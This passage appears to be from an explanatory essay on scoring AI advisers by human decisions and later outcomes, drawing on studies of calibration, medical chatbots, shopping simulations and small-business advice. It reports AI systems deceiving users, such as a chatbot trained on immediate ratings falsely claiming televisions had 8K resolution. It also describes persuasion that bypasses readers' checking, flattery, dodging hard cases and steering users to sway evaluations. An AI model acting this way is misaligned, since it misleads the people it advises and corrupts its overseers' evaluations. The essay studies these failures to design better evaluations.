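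The last step penalizes the model for drifting too far from the version the second step produced. Without this penalty, the model might learn odd phrasings that score well with the simulated reader but mean little to people.

Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model, and compared it with a version trained only to include correct answers. Human readers were about equally accurate on trivia questions with either model's paragraphs, at 60.1% with the new model and 59.6% with the comparison model. But the average gap between how sure readers were and how often they were right was 12 percentage points with the new model and 40 with the comparison model. Since the comparison model's readers were right about 60% of the time, a 40-point gap means they seem to have been certain of practically everything.

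Readers in the experiment were told to ignore what they already knew, so it measured what the text conveyed, not how much the text would help someone with knowledge of their own. With simulated readers, the gap also grew as subjects became less familiar, from 11 points on trivia to 21 on science exam questions and 34 on biomedical questions. It may be larger still for advice on a commercial lease, which is even further from trivia.

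In a test that didn't use readers' forecasts, the trained models wrote short biographies, and a higher share of their claims were correct than of the comparison model's. Band and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

Other methods reward something close to a reader's forecast. *LACIE* (2024) trains a model on whether a simulated listener accepts its answers. The model scores best when the listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, and worst when the listener accepts a wrong one. This discourages false confidence, but a yes-or-no response can't show whether the listener was 55% sure or 95% sure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that has no reader and rewards a correct answer minus a penalty based on the model's stated confidence. A model could satisfy that rule with an honest "60%" at the end of a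 paragraph that sounds certain. Scoring the reader's forecast would penalize that paragraph if readers believed the tone over the number.

### Training on people's decisions

The simulated reader in that work learned from another model, whereas *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on people's decisions. Volunteers read short posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. With each post, they saw a few hints from a leading model, such as "Look for em dashes". The hints never stated a verdict, because the researchers wanted people to examine the post themselves.

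With these hints, people were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, about as often as they would have been by chance. But the researchers could see from the decisions which hints went with good choices. They trained a simulated reader to predict how people would respond to a given post and set of hints, then rewarded a model, Qwen 3.6, for hints that made the right choice more likely.

Shu and colleagues tested the hints on 693 new people, each randomly assigned to hints from one of four training methods. People were right 63.7% of the time with hints trained with a simulated reader that had learned from human decisions, 55.1% when the simulated reader had learned from a model's decisions, and 51.0% with hints trained to win a model judge's approval. The last result is good evidence that training for approval can produce text that looks helpful but doesn't help the reader, although the approval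 came from a model, not from people. Shu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with people in which the most helpful decision aid got the worst ratings.

The trial had no group without hints, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much the best one added. It also didn't test a plain verdict. When Qwen answered as a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, so a person who copied its answers would have done better than the average in any of the four groups. The trial doesn't show whether people would copy them. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a method for training a model to point out information that adds to a recommendation the reader already has. In its study with people, a strong model's direct predictions didn't improve their accuracy, but the extra information did. A developer who wants to know whether a verdict helps will have to test the same text with and without one.

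### A trial with members of the public

Most chatbot advice comes in a conversation where the user has to supply the facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of such conversations with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

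When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. No group of people using the same models named a relevant condition more than 34.5% of the time or chose the right level of care more than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these groups on the level of care and better on the conditions.

Scored by users' decisions, the chatbots get no credit for the choice of care, though they would have looked excellent if graded only on their medical knowledge. The control group could use the internet, so the chatbots may still have been better than no help. But a developer should probably compare an adviser with what people would otherwise use.

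The conversations show where the knowledge got lost. In a sample of 30, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. The models still named a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. On average, a model suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of its suggestions were right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were right, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Much as in the café survey, users got a list of possibilities and had to make the hard choice themselves.

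A firm verdict might have helped, but the trial didn't test that. Even with all the facts, these models were wrong about the level of care in more than four cases out of ten, so firmer advice would often have been wrong. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably know more and may ask better questions. It would take a similar trial to find out how much that helps users.

### Advice tuned to a simulated reader

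Trials like these take months, so developers have good reason to replace the people in them with models. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Their performance on a scenario barely predicted how well people would do on it.

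In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) explain one reason for such failures. They score science news by how many more questions readers can answer after reading it. A model told to answer as a student had too much prior knowledge and never chose "I don't know". Its estimates of how much people would learn were almost uncorrelated with how much they did learn. The researchers then had the model answer from short notes instead of the full article, encouraged "I don't know" answers, and had it state probabilities before picking an answer. The correlation rose to about 0.26, which is still weak.

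Even so, a weak simulation can help with filtering. Soós and colleagues used theirs to choose training articles for a news-writing model. Readers of the resulting articles achieved 78% of their possible gain, against 72% for the strongest comparison model. The plain difference in scores before and after reading was too small to be statistically reliable. People also preferred the new articles in 87% of comparisons, so approval and usefulness don't always conflict.

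A simulated reader that already has the answer can give a text credit for facts it doesn't contain. *LACIE* instructed its listener model to ignore its prior knowledge, but the model had difficulty doing so, and the answers had to be hidden from it. A simulated reader may also notice details that a real one would miss. An AI adviser trained on such a reader could mention a ruinous repairs clause in a café owner's lease only once, in the ninth paragraph, without losing any score, even though a busy owner would have stopped reading at the third.

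The risk is smaller when the text is easy to interpret. In the trivia experiment, simulated readers' confidence was off by almost the same amount as people's, probably because many of the paragraphs stated percentages. The risk disappears when the model reader is the real audience. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) trains one model to write notes that another model uses to make its next decisions in a game, so the writer should suit its notes to that reader's quirks. For advice to people, a developer can use simulated readers to discard weak drafts, but should choose the final version by testing it on people who played no part in the training.

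### Persuasion that raises the score

An adviser can also improve readers' decisions by persuading them to follow its verdicts without question. Suppose its verdict is right for 70% of the test leases. If its wording is so persuasive that readers always follow the verdict, they choose correctly 70% of the time. If it explains its reasons plainly, readers might follow 80% of the right verdicts and overrule 30% of the wrong ones, and so choose correctly 65% of the time. Training that rewards correct decisions would then favour the persuasive version.

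The persuaded readers do make better choices on leases like those in the test, but they can do worse on different ones. If the adviser is right about only 40% of the new leases, readers who obey it are right 40% of the time, while readers who check its reasons in the same way as before are right 50% of the time. The obedient readers do worse because the developer's training has removed the checking that would have caught the adviser's errors.

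Better readers, who follow 90% of the right verdicts and overrule half of the wrong ones, would choose correctly 78% of the time, and the plain version would then score higher even in the test. Persuasion therefore raises scores most when the test readers know little about the subject, as most cheap test readers do. Recruiting some people who have signed a commercial lease would help, as would including many cases that the adviser gets wrong.

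Scoring readers' forecasts instead of their choices removes some of the incentive to overstate confidence. If a verdict is right 70% of the time, the text scores an average of −1.19 under the logarithmic rule when readers are 98% sure of the verdict, and −0.61 when they are 70% sure. But neither method penalizes a false reason for a true conclusion, such as an invented count of breakfast customers, so the developer has to check the facts separately.

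Advice can also persuade people without an explicit verdict. Shu and colleagues give two possible hints about the same AI-written post, in which the writer is "pumped but pretty nervous too". One hint tells people to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", and the other for "informal emotive language". Both describe the same words, but the first makes them sound like a machine's and the second like a person's. Training could have taught the model to convey its own verdict through such hints. If so, people did better because they followed that verdict, and they learned little about spotting AI writing. The researchers could test this by giving the same people new posts with no hints. Tone can also persuade people in ordinary advice. One person in the medical trial explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

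### Decisions that nobody tests

A text earns credit only for helping with the decisions that the developer thought to test. If every test reader must choose between "sign" and "don't sign", the adviser's score won't improve when it explains how to negotiate the rent, which repairs to photograph before moving in, or when to give notice. Training with a length penalty, as Shu and colleagues used, would push the adviser to leave these out. The owner might then choose the right site but lose £20,000 over the state of the roof.

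Soós and colleagues warn of a similar problem in science news, where a writer trained on readers' quiz scores could answer the likely questions and leave out the caveats. In the trivia experiment, the request for each paragraph was based on the question readers would later face, which gave the model a good indication of what to cover.

A developer can make this harder by writing many decisions for each lease and drawing a few at random after the adviser has finished. Some should have different payoffs, and others should arise months after signing, such as whether the tenant or the landlord must pay for a new boiler. At least one should let the reader pay for more information before choosing. Advice to have a solicitor read the repairs clause first can then earn credit when that is the best choice, and have the solicitor's fee deducted from its score when it isn't.

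## Scoring advice by later outcomes

A test of the lease decision counts an owner as a success if she picks the right café site, even if she then loses £20,000 over the roof. The café's accounts a year later would show the loss, even if nobody had thought to test for it. But results take time, luck affects all of them, and by then the owner will have made hundreds of other decisions. Some researchers avoid the wait by simulating what happens next.

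### Simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. For each shopper, the chatbot had a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. A larger language model played the shopper, who wanted something specific, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see the table. After the conversation, the shopper bought one product or none.

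The researchers could then calculate how well the shopper had done, which they call true utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A shopper who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,000 therefore scores 0.67.

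The chatbots learned from the shopper's preferences between pairs of conversations. In the ordinary version, the shopper judged each conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, the shopper first saw a simulated consequence of the purchase, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B under one training method, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

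| What the chatbot learned from | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after consequences simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction kept rising while true utility fell. In one example, the chatbot trained on these ratings told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, though none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper that none had it. The same pattern appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

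Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Exaggeration can't improve the simulated consequence in the same way if the simulator isn't given the conversation. The simulator can therefore make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for lying, which may be why even the chatbot's own small model worked fairly well as the simulator.

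The researchers also tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, half with each version. Participants chose from a few set questions and read pre-generated replies rather than chatting freely.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the consequence | 2.65 | 3.71 |
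| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that satisfaction at the end of a conversation can be nearly useless for telling good advice from bad.

### What a score of zero rewards

Buying nothing scores 0, so giving no verdict scores higher than giving a bad one. A chatbot that persuaded every shopper to buy nothing would average 0, which is higher than the −0.71 of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and not far below the 0.18 of the one trained with hindsight. A chatbot should recommend the cheapest option only when it is more than 50% sure that the option is suitable, the same threshold as under the earlier rule that takes off a point for each error.

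A noncommittal answer scores 0 only if the shopper then buys nothing. If one television in three is suitable and a confused shopper picks at random, the expected score is −0.33 at best. As with the penalty for abstaining, the right score for giving no verdict depends on what people do when they don't get one.

The hindsight ratings have a related gap when the user buys nothing. In the study with people, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had wrongly told them that no television was suitable. The true utility score detects this mistake on average, since the shopper gets 0 instead of up to 1, but it requires a table of everything the shopper could have bought, which is rarely available for real users.

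A café lease is also much harder to simulate than a television purchase. The television's resolution was in the table, but the simulator has to make up the café's first year. If it always predicts success for cafés on streets with a busy breakfast trade, the adviser will learn to do the same. Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the reward for deception, but the adviser still learns the simulator's errors.

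The length of the simulation matters too. Suppose each month counts $\gamma$ times as much as the month before, and the owner's reward in any month can vary over a range $R$. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ months misstates the difference between two advisers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a judgment made after one year could still be wrong by up to 88% of the largest possible difference, and one made after five years by up to 54%. These are worst cases, and an owner can usually learn something about the next year from a good first one. But some flaws take much longer to show than others. A bad repairs clause may cost nothing until the fourth winter, while a television's resolution is obvious on the first evening.

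### Personal advice and later well-being

Scoring advice by real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

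By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because the chatbot also gave tips about hobbies. More than 60% of people reported following advice that a model had classed as high-stakes.

Getting advice didn't improve people's well-being more than chatting about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage from the advice was probably small. Everyone had one of the two conversations, so the trial can't show whether both kinds helped.

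These comparisons measure the effect of offering advice, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. They chose whether to follow it, and at follow-up those who did had improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. The advice itself may not explain this difference, because people who followed tips about hobbies also improved more than those who ignored them, by 0.17. Doing almost anything new may be good for people, or those who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial can't separate these explanations.

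If a developer trains an AI adviser using only the outcomes of people who follow its advice, the adviser can score well by recommending things that only energetic, organized people will do. The few business owners who follow the advice "Get up at five and do your accounts before breakfast" might do very well, even if they would have prospered anyway. Comparing everyone who received the advice with a randomly chosen control group removes that advantage.

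In one part of the trial, Luettgau and colleagues came close to testing whether advice should commit. They randomly instructed some chatbots to give actionable advice and others to give general advice. The instruction had no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice or on their well-being. This is weak evidence against firm recommendations, because the instruction only slightly increased the number of suggestions per conversation. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user had a larger effect, raising reported uptake from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher with the details than without them, but no better than in the hobbies group.

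*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a longer study, found a similar gap between immediate and later effects. AI systems that tried to build a relationship with the user improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than systems that avoided doing so, but after a month this hadn't led to better psychosocial health. Ratings collected at the end of each conversation would still have favoured the relationship-seeking systems.

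### A business adviser in Kenya

Profits are easier to measure than well-being. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and shops offering internet access. Of these, 322 got a business assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The owners reported their revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began.

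On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profits. The estimated effect on an index of the two was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which doesn't rule out an effect. In an early draft, Otis and colleagues estimated a 3.2% to 4.4% rise in revenue and profits, about a third of what training by people typically achieves, and noted that the trial was too small to detect a change of that size.

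The average also hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in a journal, reports that the assistant made owners whose businesses started below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the harm is stronger. After correcting for testing several effects at once, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones.

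A score based on average profit could miss this harm. Suppose half the owners earn 10,000 shillings a month and lose 10%, while the other half earn 40,000 and gain 15%. Average profit rises by 2,500 shillings a month, and an adviser trained on that score would learn to give more of the same advice. To protect the poorer owners, the developer has to report their results separately or count percentage losses more heavily than percentage gains.

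Of the 322 owners given access, 275 (85%) sent the assistant at least one message. If access had no effect on the rest, the average effect on users was the overall average effect divided by 0.85, or about 0.06 standard deviations instead of 0.05. This calculation can't isolate the effect of following a particular suggestion, because the owners chose which ones to follow.

That choice seems to have mattered. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners received about 24 suggestions on average. Strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and received similar answers. But owners of weaker businesses who had the assistant were more likely to report cutting prices or advertising, by 11.8 percentage points compared with 39% in their control group. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes specific to their shop, such as renting out gaming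 accessories or finding another source of power during blackouts.

This explanation deserves some caution because it came from searching the data after the main results were in. In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues offered a different explanation, that weaker businesses asked about harder problems, but their later analysis found no clear difference in the questions.

If the current explanation is right, the assistant, like the chatbots in the medical trial, left the hardest choice to its users. An owner with 24 suggestions and enough money for two still has to work out which two to follow. The answers might well have passed a check for missing verdicts, because each suggestion was an instruction to do something.

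A firm recommendation might have helped these owners, or it might have led all of them to buy advertising. The trial didn't test this, and as of December 2026 no published field trial seems to have compared a list of suggestions with a single pick from the same adviser. A straightforward experiment would give half the owners the usual list and the other half the same list with one item marked "do this first".

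### How many cases it takes

Good advice often turns out badly. If the second café has an even chance of success, signing the lease is worth £10,000 on average, so "Sign" is the right verdict, even though signing loses the owner £80,000 half the time. The outcome of a single lease is therefore almost no evidence of whether the adviser is any good.

Averaging over many leases helps, but it takes more of them than most people would guess. Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 50% of the time and another's succeed 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of cases needed for each adviser is about

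$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. With 0.50 and 0.55 this gives about 1,560. A company that can follow 100 leases a year for each adviser would need more than 15 years, and it would have replaced both advisers long before then. Large differences are much easier to detect. Telling 70% from 50% takes only about 90 cases each.

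Five percentage points are worth £9,000 per site on this lease, and improvements between versions of an adviser are probably often about that size. Outcome scores can therefore reveal a terrible adviser fairly quickly, but they may never show which of two decent ones to release.

Testing both advisers on the same leases requires fewer leases. If only the first adviser is right on 10% of the leases and only the second is right on 5%, the same test needs about 470 leases instead of 1,560 for each adviser. But the developer has to know the right verdict for every lease, including the ones an owner would have declined. Old files on sites that opened regardless can supply these verdicts, although the news and reviews used to train a model may already include which cafés closed.

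Asking for probabilities also reduces the effect of luck on scores. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether the café succeeds or fails, so the outcome doesn't change the score of an adviser that says it doesn't know. Luck still affects the scores of forecasts further from 50%.

### Judging advice after seeing the result

A developer could show graders the advice along with what happened and ask how good the advice was, instead of counting successes. But people find it hard to judge advice fairly when they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05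 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

The original result came from only twenty students, but it has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Advisers, like the physician, choose on someone else's behalf, so they may get especially harsh ratings when things go wrong.

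Telling graders to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough. In the replication, 44 people said that the outcome shouldn't count, yet those who had read that the operation succeeded still gave higher ratings than those who had read that it failed (1.71 against 0.96). Replacing people with language models may not help either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites evidence that the models' judgments of clinical timelines also shift with the outcome. The paper also describes hindsight bias, people's related tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it happened.

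An adviser trained on such ratings would learn to avoid visible disasters. Recommending an operation with an 8% death rate would get a terrible rating 8% of the time. Advising against it would seldom look like a mistake, because raters would attribute the man's continuing pain and earlier death to his illness.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may suggest that the decision-maker knew something worrying that the judge doesn't. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies may have ignored a warning in the notes. This argument is weaker for an AI adviser, because the developer can usually read everything the user gave it. A run of similar results is more informative than a single one, because it can show that the assumed odds were wrong.

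This research is consistent with the success of hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment, where luck played little part. The television's resolution was already in the chatbot's table, so a disappointed shopper had nearly always received bad advice. An adviser can't look up whether customers will like a new café. Hindsight ratings therefore suit advice whose results depend mainly on facts the adviser could have checked. Where chance matters more, graders could rate the advice before they learn the result, or see many simulated results instead of one. A grader who reads that the café succeeded in 11 of 20 simulated years is less likely to mistake bad luck for a bad recommendation.

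### Mammography

Radiologists have worked for decades under a system that combines required verdicts with checks against outcomes. In the United States, a radiologist who reads a mammogram has to assign it a category. The standard ones come from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, and each is tied to a recommended action:

| Category | Usual next step |
|---|---|
| Negative, or benign | Routine screening |
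| Probably benign (at most a 2% chance of cancer) | Another examination in about six months |
| Suspicious, or highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy |
| Incomplete | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |

Clinics then audit the categories against later diagnoses. These outcomes are easier to interpret than those of leases, because a cancer that the radiologist missed is usually found later, whereas if a café never opens, there are no accounts to check the lease advice against.

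"Incomplete" is an abstention that leads to more tests, while "probably benign" is a hedged verdict. Both are useful, but a radiologist might also choose them to avoid being wrong. Marking a doubtful image "incomplete" lowers the risk of missing a cancer, but it means that healthy women are called back for tests and have to worry about the results. "Probably benign" delays the decision on a biopsy for six months, which is sensible if the risk of cancer is actually below 2% but dangerous if it is higher.

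Audits can limit the overuse of "incomplete" by reporting how many women each radiologist calls back. Overuse of "probably benign" is harder to prove from later diagnoses. Suppose a radiologist gives that verdict 50 times a year, and the true cancer rate among those patients is 4%, twice the limit. There is a 40% chance that at most one of the 50 will turn out to have cancer, which would put the observed rate within the limit. Auditors need several years of records, or several radiologists' records combined, to be reasonably sure.

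The share of images in each category is much easier to measure, and a sudden rise in "probably benign" is a reason to look more closely. The same measure would be useful for AI advice. If a new version's success rate improves while its share of "send me more information" answers doubles, the improvement may come from avoiding hard cases.

### Ways to earn a good record

Avoiding hard cases can make the worse adviser look better. In this invented example, adviser B does better than adviser A on easy leases and also on hard ones:

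| Adviser | Easy leases | Hard leases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) | 80% |
| B | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 59% |

A chatbot can commit on the easy questions and refer the hard ones to a solicitor, even though it can't choose its users. Assigning questions to advisers at random keeps their users comparable, but an adviser can still answer selectively, so the developer also has to count every question each adviser received, including those it referred.

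An AI can also get a good record by giving safe advice. "Keep three months' rent in reserve" and "run a market stall before you sign anything" will rarely turn out to be bad advice. As explained earlier, a success rate favours such advice, but scoring in money doesn't. Comparing the money earned with what similar owners earned without the advice also exposes advice that only sounds safe. Discounts and advertising are standard suggestions for a struggling shop, yet in Kenya they may be why the weaker businesses ended up worse off.

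An adviser can also neglect whatever the score leaves out. Della Penna connects the scoring of AI advice to older economics research on employees who improve a performance measure at the expense of the employer's real goal. The score leaves out anything that happens after the follow-up ends, so an adviser scored on two months of profit has a reason not to recommend a refrigerator that would lower profit now but pay for itself in a year. Even if the score covered ten years of the owner's profit, the adviser might recommend a plan that ruins the owner's health or underpays the staff.

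Personal advice has the same problem when it affects people who never spoke to the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act for the benefit of others. Telling a user that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault might raise the user's well-being for a few weeks, and this would look like a success in a trial that surveys only users.

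An adviser scored on the accuracy of its predictions can raise its score by steering people towards predictable results. Joint scoring, described earlier, deals with an adviser that criticises one site to avoid a risky forecast. A chatbot that advises the same owner for months could steer them more gradually. It might keep bringing up a franchise, whose takings vary little between branches, until the owner gives up on the independent café they wanted. Scoring the adviser on the owner's results instead of its accuracy would remove this reason to steer.

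Many outcome scores will come from asking users how things went, and the advice can influence their answers. In the UK trial, people who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the gap was the same for tips about hobbies. People also followed advice more often in conversations with more flattery, though this was only a correlation. An adviser trained on such reports could score well by getting people to act on its suggestions and feel good about it.

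Raising the reward for good outcomes doesn't always fix this. Della Penna gives a condition under which honest advice pays:

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the reward an adviser gains by being honest when it can't influence its own evaluation, not a discount as before. $D$ is what it could gain from swaying the decision, $L$ is the most that a change in the evaluation can change its reward, and $\varepsilon$ is how far its own words can shift the evaluation. Suppose $\gamma = 0.3$, $D = 0.15$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.35, which is more than $\gamma$, so honesty isn't guaranteed to be the adviser's better option. Doubling all the rewards doubles $\gamma$ and $L$ but not $D$, and the condition then holds because 0.6 is more than 0.55. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the last term is 0.4 before the doubling, which already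 exceeds $\gamma$, and it grows as fast as $\gamma$ does, so no increase in the rewards will make the condition hold.

The developer then has to reduce the adviser's influence on the evaluation, which random checks can do. If a random half of the evaluations come from the café's accounts instead of the owner's opinion, $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The adviser must not be able to predict which cafés the developer will check.
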